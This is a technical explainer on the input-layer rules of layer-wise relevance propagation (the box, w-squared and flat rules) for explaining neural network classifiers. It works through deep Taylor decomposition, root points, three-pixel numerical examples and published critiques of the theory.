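# Input-layer rules in layer-wise relevance propagation: the box, w-squared and flat rules

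## Relevance propagation and why the input layer needs its own rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining one output of a neural network by dividing it among the inputs. For example, if a network gives a photograph a score for the class "boat", LRP divides that score among the photograph's pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, written R. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. The developers' web page, Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, lists later extensions to recurrent networks and to clustering, so the inputs need not be pixels.

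Colouring each pixel by its relevance produces a heatmap, an image of the same size as the input. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to microscope images of tissue and shows pixels that count for a class in red and pixels that count against it in blue, on a scale from −1 to 1. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, each with its own relevance, and the three relevances are usually added together.

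Relevance differs from sensitivity, which is the effect a small change in a pixel would have on the score. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a linear classifier, whose score is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight. A pixel's relevance is its term in that sum, and its sensitivity is the squared weight, whatever the pixel's value. In a photograph of a scooter, the empty street has high sensitivity because motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score, but it has little relevance because it contains no such shapes.

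### From the output score back to the pixels

LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass. Each neuron j takes the values x_i from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight w_ij, adds a constant b_j (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function. In most image networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative results by zero:

$$x_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

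The backward pass starts from the output score to be explained. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues explain why a network classifies a photograph as "rooster". They start from the rooster score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. In the resulting heatmap, the bird's head and comb have the most relevance. The user can also start from the score of a different class to see which pixels support an answer the network did not give.

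From the top, relevance moves down one layer at a time. Each neuron j splits its relevance R_j into messages, one for each neuron i that feeds it, and a neuron's own relevance is the sum of the messages that arrive from above:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Together the two equations imply that relevance is conserved, so the total relevance is the same in every layer and the pixels' relevances add up to the output score. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current into each node equals the current out of it, so the same is true of the whole circuit.

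Conservation makes it meaningful to sum relevance over a region. One can draw a box around an object and compare the relevance inside and outside it to see how much of the score came from the surroundings. In Samek and colleagues' comparison of 20 object categories, most of the relevance for "airplane" and "sheep" lies inside the box, while the surroundings contribute much more for "chair" and "sofa".

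But conservation barely constrains the relevance of individual pixels. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two heatmaps that satisfy it but explain nothing: one spreads the score evenly over the whole image, and the other puts all of it on the first pixel. Both also meet the paper's other formal requirement, that no relevance be negative. Bach and colleagues accordingly define LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms can meet. The explanation depends mainly on how each neuron splits its relevance among its inputs.

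### One formula, many rules

Nearly all the ways of splitting have a common form, which *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) sets out together with a table of rules:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here q_ij measures how much input i contributed to neuron j, and the fraction is the input's share of that neuron's relevance. A propagation rule is a choice of q. Each neuron's shares sum to one by construction, so conservation holds for any q as long as the denominator is not zero. Multiplying all of a neuron's q values by the same nonzero constant leaves the shares unchanged.

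The basic rule, also called LRP-0 or the z-rule, sets

$$q_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

This is the amount input i added to the neuron's sum in the forward pass. An input's share is negative if its contribution has the opposite sign to the sum. Shares can also grow very large when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 10 and −9.9 give a denominator of 0.1 and shares of 100 and −99. The standard remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (2016) adds the convention that 0/0 counts as 0, for neurons that received no contributions.

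The rule must also specify how to treat the bias, which is part of the neuron's sum but belongs to no input. Bach and colleagues first state the rule without the bias, as here, and later include it in the denominator. In the second version, the bias absorbs or injects some relevance, so relevance is only approximately conserved.

The z-plus rule keeps the positive weights and sets the rest to zero:

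$$q_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}^{+}$$

If no input is negative, every q is zero or positive, so all shares lie between 0 and 1 and the cancellation just described cannot happen. An input with a negative weight receives no relevance, however large its value. Montavon and colleagues prove that, for non-negative inputs and a network with one hidden layer and no positive biases, the rule conserves relevance and never produces a negative score.

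In the hidden layers of a ReLU network that condition always holds, because a ReLU cannot output a negative number. Zero also has a fixed meaning there: the neuron did not respond. Giving it no relevance is at least a defensible reading, since whatever pattern it detects was not found in the image. (One could object that a silent neuron with a negative weight still helps the neuron above it, by staying silent. The z-plus rule ignores this.)

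### What goes wrong at the pixels

Raw inputs come with no such guarantee, because their values depend on how the data is encoded, and encodings vary even within the LRP literature. The Atari-playing network in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* takes brightness values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Montavon and colleagues encode handwritten digits from −0.5 (black) to 1.5 (white). Bach and colleagues use two encodings for the same digits, one that shifts the pixel values to an average of zero and one that runs from −1 for blank paper to 1 for ink. Three of these four encodings contain negative inputs, and zero does not mean that a pixel is missing in any of them.

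A single ReLU neuron illustrates the consequences. Suppose it has three input pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The pixel values are x = (1, 0, 0.5), the weights are (2, −1, 1) and the bias is −0.5. The neuron's sum is 2 + 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so its activation is 2. Let its relevance also be 2, as it would be if this neuron were the output.

Under the basic rule, the contributions are 2, 0 and 0.5, which sum to 2.5. The shares are therefore 0.8, 0 and 0.2, and the relevances are (1.6, 0, 0.4). Including the bias in the denominator would give relevances of (2, 0, 0.5), which break conservation because they sum to 2.5 instead of 2. The z-plus rule gives the same relevances as the basic rule because the only negative weight applies to a pixel whose value is zero.

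The second pixel receives no relevance under either rule, although the neuron is active partly because that pixel is dark. Turning it white would reduce the sum from 2 to 1 and halve the activation. Turning the third pixel black would reduce the sum only to 1.5, yet that pixel receives a relevance of 0.4.

There is a case for the basic rule's answer. A pixel with the value zero adds zero to the sum, and a literal account of the sum has nothing to enter for it. The trouble is that this account depends on where the coding happens to put zero. Recode the same image from −1 (black) to 1 (white), halve the weights, and change the bias from −0.5 to 0.5. The neuron now computes exactly the same activation for every possible image, but the basic rule returns a different explanation:

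| | First pixel (white) | Second pixel (black) | Third pixel (grey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, coded 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Relevance, basic rule | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Value, coded −1 to 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Weight | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relevance, basic rule | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

The black pixel now has a third of the relevance and the grey pixel has none. The basic rule measures every contribution relative to an input of all zeros. Whether that input is a sensible point of comparison depends on the data, and the rule does not take this into account.

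The z-plus rule works worse with the second coding. If the third pixel is also black, the values are (1, −1, −1) and the activation is 1.5. The q values are 1, 0 and −0.5, their sum is 0.5, and the relevances are (3, 0, −1.5). The first pixel receives twice the relevance available, and the third receives a negative score, though the rule was meant to exclude negative scores. If the first pixel's value drops to 0.5, the denominator becomes zero while the neuron is still active, and the rule is undefined. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* instead takes the positive part of the whole product x_i w_ij. This version gives the same result for non-negative inputs and makes every term non-negative when inputs are negative. A pixel with the value zero still receives no relevance.

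How much this matters in a real image depends on whether the network uses dark or blank areas. There is good evidence that some networks do. In digit experiments by Bach and colleagues, the empty space at the top of a handwritten "4" received strong positive relevance, because a stroke there would close the loop and make a "9". They tested such scores by inverting the blank pixels with the highest relevance. The network's score for the correct digit fell quickly, and threes turned into eights. They had coded pixels from −1 to 1 partly so that blank pixels could also serve as evidence. If blank pixels had been coded as zero, a rule that multiplies by the pixel value would have given them no relevance.

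Most of the screen in *Breakout* is black background, so most of the Atari network's input pixels are zero. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* uses the z-plus rule in the layers above the lowest one. It notes that the same rule at the input would give the background no relevance, wherever on the screen the network was responding. It therefore uses a rule for the lowest layer that does not multiply by the pixel value.

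The general remedy is to keep the hidden layers' rules and use a separate input rule for the last step onto the raw data. Three input rules are common, and each fits the formula above with a different q. The w-squared rule assigns shares in proportion to the squared weights and is meant for inputs that can take any real value. The box rule, also called the z-B rule, is for inputs with a known minimum and maximum, such as pixels, and measures each contribution from one of those two limits instead of from zero. The flat rule gives every input connected to a neuron an equal share. The w-squared and box rules come from deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that derives each rule from a choice of reference input, or root point, at which the neuron's relevance would be zero.

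## Root points and the w-squared rule

The basic rule always compares a pixel with zero. Deep Taylor decomposition, introduced by Montavon and colleagues, instead compares the input with a chosen root point and divides the neuron's relevance according to how the two differ. The root point should be an input that could really occur, so assumptions about which inputs are possible limit the choice, and the chosen root point determines the rule.

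### One expansion for each neuron

The theory takes its name from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point from its value and slopes at that point. If f is the function to explain and x̃ is a root point, so that f(x̃) = 0, the first-order expansion is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \varepsilon$$

Each term in the sum involves one input, and Montavon and colleagues take that term as the input's relevance. The remainder ε contains the effects of curvature. Most of these effects depend on several inputs at once, so there is no simple way to assign them to individual inputs, and the method leaves them out.

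In the paper's example, the input is a photograph of a building, and a good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. Subtracting the root point from the input leaves only the building, so the trees and sky around it receive no relevance. In general, a good root point removes whatever the function detects and changes as little else as possible. This suggests choosing the root point nearest to the input.

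Searching for a root point of a whole network is slow and can fail, because the output is a complicated function of the pixels and a step-by-step search can get stuck. Even a successful search can be useless, because tiny changes to an image can greatly alter a deep network's output, so the nearest root point may look the same as the original photograph. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand each neuron separately. A neuron is a weighted sum cut off at zero, so its root points are easy to find, and a single backward pass combines the results.

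They call a method conservative if it satisfies conservation for every input, and positive if no pixel ever has a negative relevance:

$$\sum_p R_p(x) = f(x), \qquad R_p(x) \ge 0$$

A method is consistent if it is both conservative and positive. When the output is zero, a consistent method must return an empty heatmap, whereas a method that is only conservative could return positive and negative relevances that cancel. Positivity assumes that nothing in the image counts against the class, so a consistent heatmap cannot show that a pixel lowered the score. If the relevance at every neuron is divided consistently among its inputs, the whole heatmap is also consistent.

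The derivation of the input rules starts from a network with one layer of ReLU neurons, whose biases are all zero or negative. The output is the sum of the neurons' activations x_j, and its relevance equals its value. Activations cannot be negative, so the sum is zero only when every activation is zero, and that is the only admissible root point. The slope of the output with respect to each activation is 1. Each neuron's relevance R_j therefore equals its activation x_j, and the remaining step is to divide R_j among the pixels.

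### From a search direction to a rule

Take an active neuron, whose relevance is R_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j. The expression on the right is the pre-activation, the neuron's sum before the ReLU. The inputs at which it equals zero form a plane (with more than three inputs, a hyperplane), and every point on that plane is a root point. To pick one, start at the actual input x and move along a line in some direction v:

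$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + t\,v_i$$

The number t determines how far to move. At the new point the pre-activation is R_j + t Σ_i v_i w_ij. Setting this to zero gives

$$t = -\frac{R_j}{\sum_i v_i w_{ij}}$$

The difference between the input and the root point is x_i − x̃_i = −t v_i. As long as the neuron is active, its slope with respect to input i is the weight w_ij. Multiplying the slope by the difference gives the relevance that input i receives from neuron j:

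$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = w_{ij}(x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j$$

Searching for a root point along a direction v gives the common form of the LRP rules, with q_ij = v_i w_ij. Doubling or reversing v makes no difference, because the factor cancels. The bias affects only the size of R_j, so it has no term of its own. The expansion has no remainder, because the neuron is exactly linear between x and the plane where its pre-activation is zero. The search fails only along directions at right angles to the weight vector, where the pre-activation never changes. An inactive neuron needs no search, because its input is already a root point and it has no relevance to pass on.

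The paper's supplement turns this derivation into a recipe with three steps:

1. For each active neuron, choose a line or segment that starts at the input x and runs in a direction v.
2. Check that the line or segment lies within the set of possible inputs and contains at least one root point.
3. Insert v into the formula above.

Assumptions about the data enter at the second step. The basic rule comes from v = x, the direction of the line between the input and zero. A neuron with a non-positive bias is inactive when all inputs are zero, so that line must cross the plane on the way. The z-plus rule comes from moving only the inputs with positive weights towards zero, which also leads to a root point and keeps non-negative inputs non-negative. The box rule comes from moving each pixel towards one of its two limits.

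### The nearest root point

If the inputs can be any real numbers, every line lies within the set of possible inputs. There is then no obstacle to using the nearest root point. The shortest path from a point to a plane meets the plane at right angles, and a neuron's weight vector is at right angles to its plane. So v_i = w_ij, and the root point and relevances are

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2} R_j, \qquad R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2} R_j$$

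This is the w-squared rule. The shares do not depend on the input values, because the shortest path to the plane runs in the same direction from every starting point. The input affects only the length of the path.

The rule is consistent because squares cannot be negative and the shares sum to one. The shares are undefined for a neuron whose weights are all zero, but such a neuron never activates if its bias is zero or negative. The shares depend only on the weights, so software can compute them once for a trained network and reuse them for every heatmap.

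The three-pixel neuron from the previous examples has weights (2, −1, 1) and a bias of −0.5. For the input (1, 0, 0.5), its activation and relevance are both 2. The squared weights are 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 6, so t = −2/6 and the nearest root point is (0.333, 0.333, 0.167).

| | First pixel (white) | Second pixel (black) | Third pixel (grey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 1 |
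| Nearest root point | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Value minus root point | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0.333 |
| Relevance, w-squared rule | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Relevance, basic rule | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The black pixel now receives relevance, because it is darker than it would be at the root point and its weight is negative. The w-squared rule also gives the same answer when the pixels run from −1 to 1. The weights are then (1, −0.5, 0.5), and their squares are still in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1. (Rescaling some inputs and not others would change the ratio, which matters for data measured in mixed units.)

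However, the rule gives the second and third pixels equal relevance whatever their values are, because their weights have the same magnitude.

### What the input still decides

Although the shares are fixed, heatmaps differ between images because the input determines how much relevance, R_j, each neuron holds. For a single neuron, the pattern stays the same and only its strength varies. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, describe the rule as sensitivity (the squared weight) multiplied by saliency (the neuron's activation). The w-squared rule resembles some older methods that rank a network's inputs by the absolute size of their weights, but its dependence on R_j produces a separate explanation for each image.

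A second neuron makes the difference visible. Call the neuron above A, and let neuron B have weights (−1, 2, 1) and the same bias of −0.5. B divides its relevance in the ratio 1 : 4 : 1. If the output is the sum of the two activations, three images give these results:

| Pixel values | Relevance of A | Relevance of B | Relevance of the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0.5) | 2 | 0 | (1.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
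| (0, 1, 0.5) | 0 | 2 | (0.333, 1.333, 0.333) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.417, 0.417, 0.167) |

Each heatmap mixes two fixed patterns in proportions that depend on the image. In a real network the mixture has far more patterns, one for each neuron in the first layer.

### A root point that no image contains

The assumption that inputs can take any value is false for pixels. If the third pixel in the example is darkened from 0.5 to 0.1, neuron A's activation falls to 1.6 and its nearest root point becomes (0.467, 0.267, −0.167). On a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel can have the value −0.167.

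The relevances are (1.067, 0.267, 0.267). The third pixel receives 0.267, although turning it completely black would reduce the activation by only 0.1. The other 0.167 corresponds to making the pixel darker than black. If the pixel is already black, the activation is 1.5 and the pixel still receives 0.25. Because its weight is positive, no other pixel value would give a lower activation, so it is unclear what contribution the 0.25 could represent.

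Montavon and colleagues list the w-squared rule as unsuitable for inputs that cannot be negative and for inputs with fixed limits. Their argument for the rule covers only inputs that can take any real value.

### Carrying the rule into a deep network

So far each neuron's relevance has equaled its activation. This no longer holds in a deeper network, because R_j also depends on the layers above, whose activations depend on the same pixels. To expand R_j, one first needs a formula for it in terms of the layer below, which Montavon and colleagues call a relevance model.

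They offer two. In the first, an additional small network learns to predict the relevance of each neuron. The second needs no training. It writes the relevance as a product,

$$R_j = x_j c_j$$

and treats c_j as a positive constant. R_j is then the output of a ReLU neuron whose weights and bias are c_j times the original ones. The factor c_j cancels from the shares, so the rules derived for one layer apply unchanged.

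The product form must hold again in each layer on the way down. With the z-plus rule it does, because x_i is a factor in every message that input i receives:

$$R_i = x_i \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^{+}} R_j = x_i c_i$$

The w-squared rule has no factor x_i, so the argument cannot continue below a layer that uses it. This does not matter at the pixels because there is no layer below them. Montavon and colleagues therefore require the z-plus rule in every layer except the first, where the w-squared or box rule can replace it.

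c_i is not strictly constant, because x_i appears in its denominators and the relevances R_j vary too. In the 2016 summary, Montavon and colleagues argue that x_i has little effect on c_i because the effect is diluted among the contributions of many other neurons. That is reasonable when a single input changes, but moving to a root point usually changes many inputs at once, and their effects on c_i need not cancel.

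### Does the theory justify the rule?

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory does not provide the justification it appears to. One objection is that knowing the possible inputs does not determine a root point. In the running example, turning only the first pixel black gives the point (0, 0, 0.5). The neuron's pre-activation there is zero, and all three values lie between 0 and 1, so this is an admissible root point. The resulting relevances, (2, 0, 0), are consistent and assign everything to the first pixel.

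For a single neuron with no zero weights and unrestricted inputs, any division of the relevance, even an unreasonable one, corresponds to some root point. Setting v_i = s_i / w_ij gives each input i the share s_i, for any shares that sum to one. Requiring the root point to lie within the pixel range rules out some divisions but leaves many others.

The w-squared rule avoids this ambiguity by taking the nearest root point, which is unique. However, nearness is an additional criterion that does not come from the data. It is reasonable to prefer the root point that changes the input as little as possible, but it is also reasonable to prefer one that changes only a few pixels, which would often be a different point. Sixt and Landgraf contrast the theory with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Shapley values are the only solution that satisfies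 a set of four axioms, and deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

They also point to a 2019 overview by the method's developers, which recommends a mixture of rules for deep networks. It bases the choice on properties such as how widely relevance should spread, and advises asking users which kind of explanation they find easiest to understand. This is sensible practical advice, but it does not derive the rule from the set of possible inputs.

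A more general version of the objection applies to the exact theory, which expands each layer's relevance function in turn. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points stay the same for small changes to the input, the explanation is the network's gradient multiplied by the difference between input and root point, plus any relevance remaining at the root point. With a root point of zero and no relevance there, this is the method of multiplying each input by its gradient. If the root points vary with the input, as those of the w-squared rule do, the explanation also contains a term for how fast they vary, and the theory does not limit that term. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation.

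This is a serious objection to the theory, but it does not make w-squared heatmaps arbitrary. In practice, LRP treats c_j as constant and never computes the additional term. Once the user has chosen the rule, its output is fully determined. The objection shows that a derivation is weak evidence for a rule, since a competing rule could have one too.

### Leaving the linear region

Another objection is that the first-order expansion may be inaccurate. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions within which its slopes are constant. The expansion is exact if the root point lies in the same region as the input. If it lies in another region, the slopes there may be quite different, and there is no bound on the error.

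A single neuron stays active all the way from the input to the plane. In the 2016 summary, the root point lies just on the active side, where the output is close to zero. But in a network, moving to one neuron's root point can switch another neuron on or off. If the second pixel in the running example changes from 0 to 0.2, neuron A's activation is 1.8 and its nearest root point is (0.4, 0.5, 0.2). Neuron B is inactive at the input, with a pre-activation of −0.6, but switches on along the way to A's root point, where its pre-activation is 0.3.

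In the network that adds A and B, this doesn't matter, because A's relevance is its own activation. In a network with more layers above, A's relevance may also depend on B's activation. The factor c_j for neuron A can then change between the input and the root point, although the derivation treats it as constant.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that decomposing the network layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted area for root points, even though each layer is simple. The root points for a layer must still lie within a linear region of the whole network above that layer. These regions can be tiny, and their number can grow exponentially with the network's depth.

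They tested how often the root points stay inside. Their network had ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU neurons each, with random weights and non-positive biases. They did not train it, arguing that one network that violates the premise is enough to disprove a general claim. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they computed the root points explicitly and compared the slopes there with the slopes at the input.

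All four rules in the test, including the w-squared rule, had some root points in a different region from the original input. The gamma rule lies between the basic rule and the z-plus rule and gives extra weight to positive contributions. For this rule, the network's slopes at the root point matched those at the input in 38.70% of cases. The share of root points in the same region may be lower, because two separate regions can have the same slopes. For 13.85% of the gamma rule's root points, the network's output was the same as at the original input, so moving to them removes none of the output and they can hardly serve to explain it.

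The test shows that the usual rules do not always keep their root points where the expansion is exact. It does not measure how much this degrades the heatmaps, and a random network with ten inputs is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in a trained image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf plausibly expect larger networks to do worse because they have more regions, but they did not measure this.

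### Negative biases and the origin

Montavon and colleagues require non-positive biases so that the origin, where every input value is zero, is always a root point. Sixt and Landgraf's narrower objection to this requirement is that the origin may have the right output but the wrong slopes. If every bias is −1, every neuron is inactive at the origin and the slopes there are zero. An expansion there would give every pixel a relevance of zero, even for an input with a large output.

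This is correct, and it counts against using the origin as the root point for a whole network, but it is a weaker objection to the rules for individual neurons. The basic rule expands at the point where the line towards the origin crosses the neuron's plane. In the running example that point is (0.2, 0, 0.1), which the line reaches well before the origin. The condition on the bias only guarantees that this crossing exists. The w-squared rule doesn't need the condition, because the line along the weight vector always meets the plane unless all the weights are zero.

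The condition still matters when applying the other rules to existing networks. Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias in two large image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, as an additional neuron that could receive relevance. The relevance these neurons receive does not reach the pixels.

### The rules as heuristics

In the 2016 summary, Montavon and colleagues take the Taylor decomposition to be correct for simple models such as a single neuron. They then extend it to restricted inputs and to several layers, trying to change it as little as possible. They also say that how best to measure a decomposition's quality is an open question. Later writers have made stronger claims. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview of explanation methods that cites the theoretical underpinning of LRP as a reason to trust the method.

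The objections defeat the stronger claims for the w-squared rule, but several of its properties still hold. Conservation and positivity follow from the arithmetic of the shares, so they hold for any non-negative relevances from the layer above, whether or not the expansion is valid. The nearest-root-point interpretation is exact for a single neuron and for the network with one layer. Under the w-squared rule, unlike the basic rule, shifting all the pixel values and adjusting the biases to match leaves the explanation unchanged. These properties are useful in a heuristic, but they do not establish that the heatmap of a deep network shows what the network relied on.

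There is also evidence of a possible problem that arises mainly above the input layer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, examined a range of methods that propagate relevance backwards, including LRP and deep Taylor decomposition. They found that the explanations from every method except DeepLIFT were independent of the parameters of the later layers. This happens with the z-plus rule because each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices quickly approaches a matrix that always returns the same pattern, with only its scale changing. Normalising the heatmap for display removes the scale as well.

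Arras and colleagues had reported in 2022 that z-plus heatmaps picked out the right objects in a visual question-answering task, which seemed to contradict this. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network to an accuracy of 93.47% and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmaps changed with the question asked about the image, but barely changed when the explanation was for a wrong answer instead of the right one. Sixt and Landgraf attribute this to the network's design, which combines an encoding of the question with the image features at each pair of locations. The heatmap could therefore highlight the object the question is about without reflecting which answer the later layers chose.

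An input rule cannot repair this failure. If the first layer's neurons hold the same pattern of relevance for every answer, fixed shares produce the same heatmap every time. Combining different rules in the hidden layers helps to some extent. Sixt and Landgraf report that using the basic rule in the fully connected layers, which usually come last in an image classifier, makes the heatmaps depend on the class again. But if the convolutional layers still use the z-plus rule, the class mostly affects how strongly the heatmap highlights each area of the image, and the detail within an area stays the same.

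The root point at −0.167 lies outside the pixel range, which is a separate fault. It arises in a single neuron, where the expansion is exact, and choosing a root point within the range fixes it.

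## The box rule for pixels with a fixed range

A pixel in an image file has a lowest and a highest possible value. If l_i and h_i are these bounds for pixel i, the possible images are those with

$$l_i \le x_i \le h_i \quad \text{for every pixel } i$$

The images whose pixel values all lie within the fixed range form a box with one dimension per pixel. For three pixels with values from 0 to 1, the box is a cube. The box rule keeps every root point inside the box by searching from the image towards one of the corners.

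### The least favourable corner

Each neuron has its own corner. A pixel with a positive weight excites the neuron least at its lower bound, and a pixel with a negative weight excites it least at its upper bound. Setting every pixel to its least favourable value gives the corner

$$u_{ij} = \begin{cases} l_i & \text{if } w_{ij} > 0 \\ h_i & \text{if } w_{ij} < 0 \end{cases}$$

The corner gives neuron j the lowest sum of any image in the box. The neuron in the running example has weights (2, −1, 1) and a bias of −0.5, so its corner is (0, 1, 0), and its sum there is −1.5.

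Montavon and colleagues look for the root point on the straight segment between this corner and the image. Both ends lie in the box, so the whole segment does too. If the neuron is active at the image and inactive at the corner, its sum passes through zero somewhere on the way, and the root point is where that happens. The search direction is v_i = x_i − u_ij, and inserting it into the general formula q_ij = v_i w_ij gives the rule:

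$$q_{ij} = x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^{+} - h_i w_{ij}^{-}, \qquad R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here w⁻ is the counterpart of w⁺: the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The two add up to w.

The first term of q is the same as in the basic rule, and setting both bounds to zero recovers that rule exactly. The other two terms depend on the weights and the bounds but not on the image. Montavon and colleagues note that these terms are meant to prevent negative relevance, unlike the constant that stabilises the basic rule's denominator.

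### Weight times distance

Replacing w by w⁺ + w⁻ and collecting terms makes the formula easier to read:

$$q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^{+} + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^{-}$$

At most one of the two products is nonzero for any given weight. In either case, q is the size of the weight multiplied by the pixel's distance from its least favourable value. This is how much the neuron's sum would fall if that pixel alone moved to that value.

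For the image (1, 0, 0.5), the neuron's relevance is 2 and the q values are 2, 1 and 0.5. The q values sum to 3.5, so the root point lies 2/3.5 of the way from the image to the corner.

| | First pixel (white) | Second pixel (black) | Third pixel (grey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Least favourable value | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q, box rule | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Root point | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.214 |
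| Relevance, box rule | 1.143 | 0.571 | 0.286 |
| Relevance, w-squared rule | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Relevance, basic rule | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The box rule gives the black pixel twice the relevance of the grey one, which matches how far the sum falls when each pixel moves to its least favourable value. The basic rule gives the grey pixel more relevance than the black one, and the w-squared rule gives them equal relevance.

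With a lower bound of zero, the box rule and the z-plus rule have the same q values for positive weights. They differ for pixels with negative weights, which the z-plus rule leaves unchanged and the box rule moves towards white. The box rule can do this because pixel values have an upper bound, unlike ReLU outputs.

The box rule also avoids the impossible root point that the w-squared rule produced. With the third pixel darkened to 0.1, the box rule's root point is (0.484, 0.516, 0.048), and the dark pixel's relevance is 0.052, compared with 0.267 under the w-squared rule. A completely black third pixel would get no relevance, because no other allowed value would excite the neuron less.

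### Why no share is negative

For any image in the box, x_i − l_i and w⁺ are both zero or positive, and x_i − h_i and w⁻ are both zero or negative. Both products in the formula for q are therefore zero or positive, and so is q.

The denominator needs slightly more care, since it could still be zero. Adding up the q values for neuron j gives

$$\sum_i q_{ij} = z_j - p_j$$

where z_j is the neuron's sum for the actual image and p_j is its sum at the corner, the lowest possible for any image in the box. In the example this is 2 − (−1.5) = 3.5. If p_j is zero or negative, the denominator is at least as large as the activation, so an active neuron never divides by zero. The denominator can vanish only when every pixel with a nonzero weight is already at its least favourable value. The neuron is then inactive and has nothing to pass on. (The proof in the paper's supplement reaches the same conclusion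 by going through the four ways in which a single q can be zero.)

When a neuron's relevance equals its activation, the box rule converts q into relevance by multiplying it by z_j / (z_j − p_j), which is at most 1. A pixel therefore never receives more relevance from that neuron than the amount by which it could lower the sum on its own, a limit that the basic rule lacks.

The proof shows that the shares are non-negative, but a heatmap can still contain negative values if the relevance arriving from the layer above is negative. For example, Zennit, a Python library for LRP, has a preset called EpsilonGammaBox that uses the box rule at the input, the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, and the basic rule with a small added constant in the fully connected layers. The latter two rules both allow negative relevance, so negative pixels in such a heatmap don't necessarily indicate a problem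 at the input.

### The nearest root on one segment

The box rule takes the nearest root point on a single segment, and other root points in the box may be closer. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison of methods that the rule does not use the nearest root point in the box.

In the running example, the box rule's root point is not the nearest one inside the cube. For the image (1, 0, 0.5), it is 0.857 away, while the w-squared rule's root point, (0.333, 0.333, 0.167), is also inside the cube and only 0.816 away. When the third pixel is 0.1, the w-squared root point falls outside the cube. The nearest root point inside is then (0.4, 0.3, 0), at a distance of 0.678, compared with 0.732 for the box rule's. Expanding at that nearest point would give relevances of (1.2, 0.3, 0.1) instead of the box rule's (1.032, 0.516, 0.052).

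The search for the nearest root point moves each pixel in proportion to its weight and stops any pixel that reaches its bound. The box rule instead moves each pixel in proportion to its distance from its least favourable value. The black pixel in this example is a full unit from that value, so it receives much more relevance under the box rule.

Montavon and colleagues restrict the search because finding the nearest root in a constrained space can be difficult in general. Saving computation is probably the better reason. For one neuron and a box, finding the nearest root isn't especially difficult, because the only unknown is how far to move before the sum reaches zero. But one would have to repeat the search for every neuron and every image, and the box rule replaces it with a few matrix multiplications.

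The box rule keeps each pixel within its range but does not account for how pixels vary together. The corner for a large filter is an image that is black wherever the filter has a positive weight and white wherever it has a negative one. This pattern is within the bounds but would hardly ever occur in a photograph, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The root point stops short of the corner, so it is less extreme, but it is still shifted from the input towards a pattern chosen without regard to what photographs look like.

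### Setting the bounds

The bounds must be in the same units as the network's inputs. They are 0 and 1 for raw pixel values stored as fractions, and −0.5 and 1.5 for the handwritten digits that Montavon and colleagues use.

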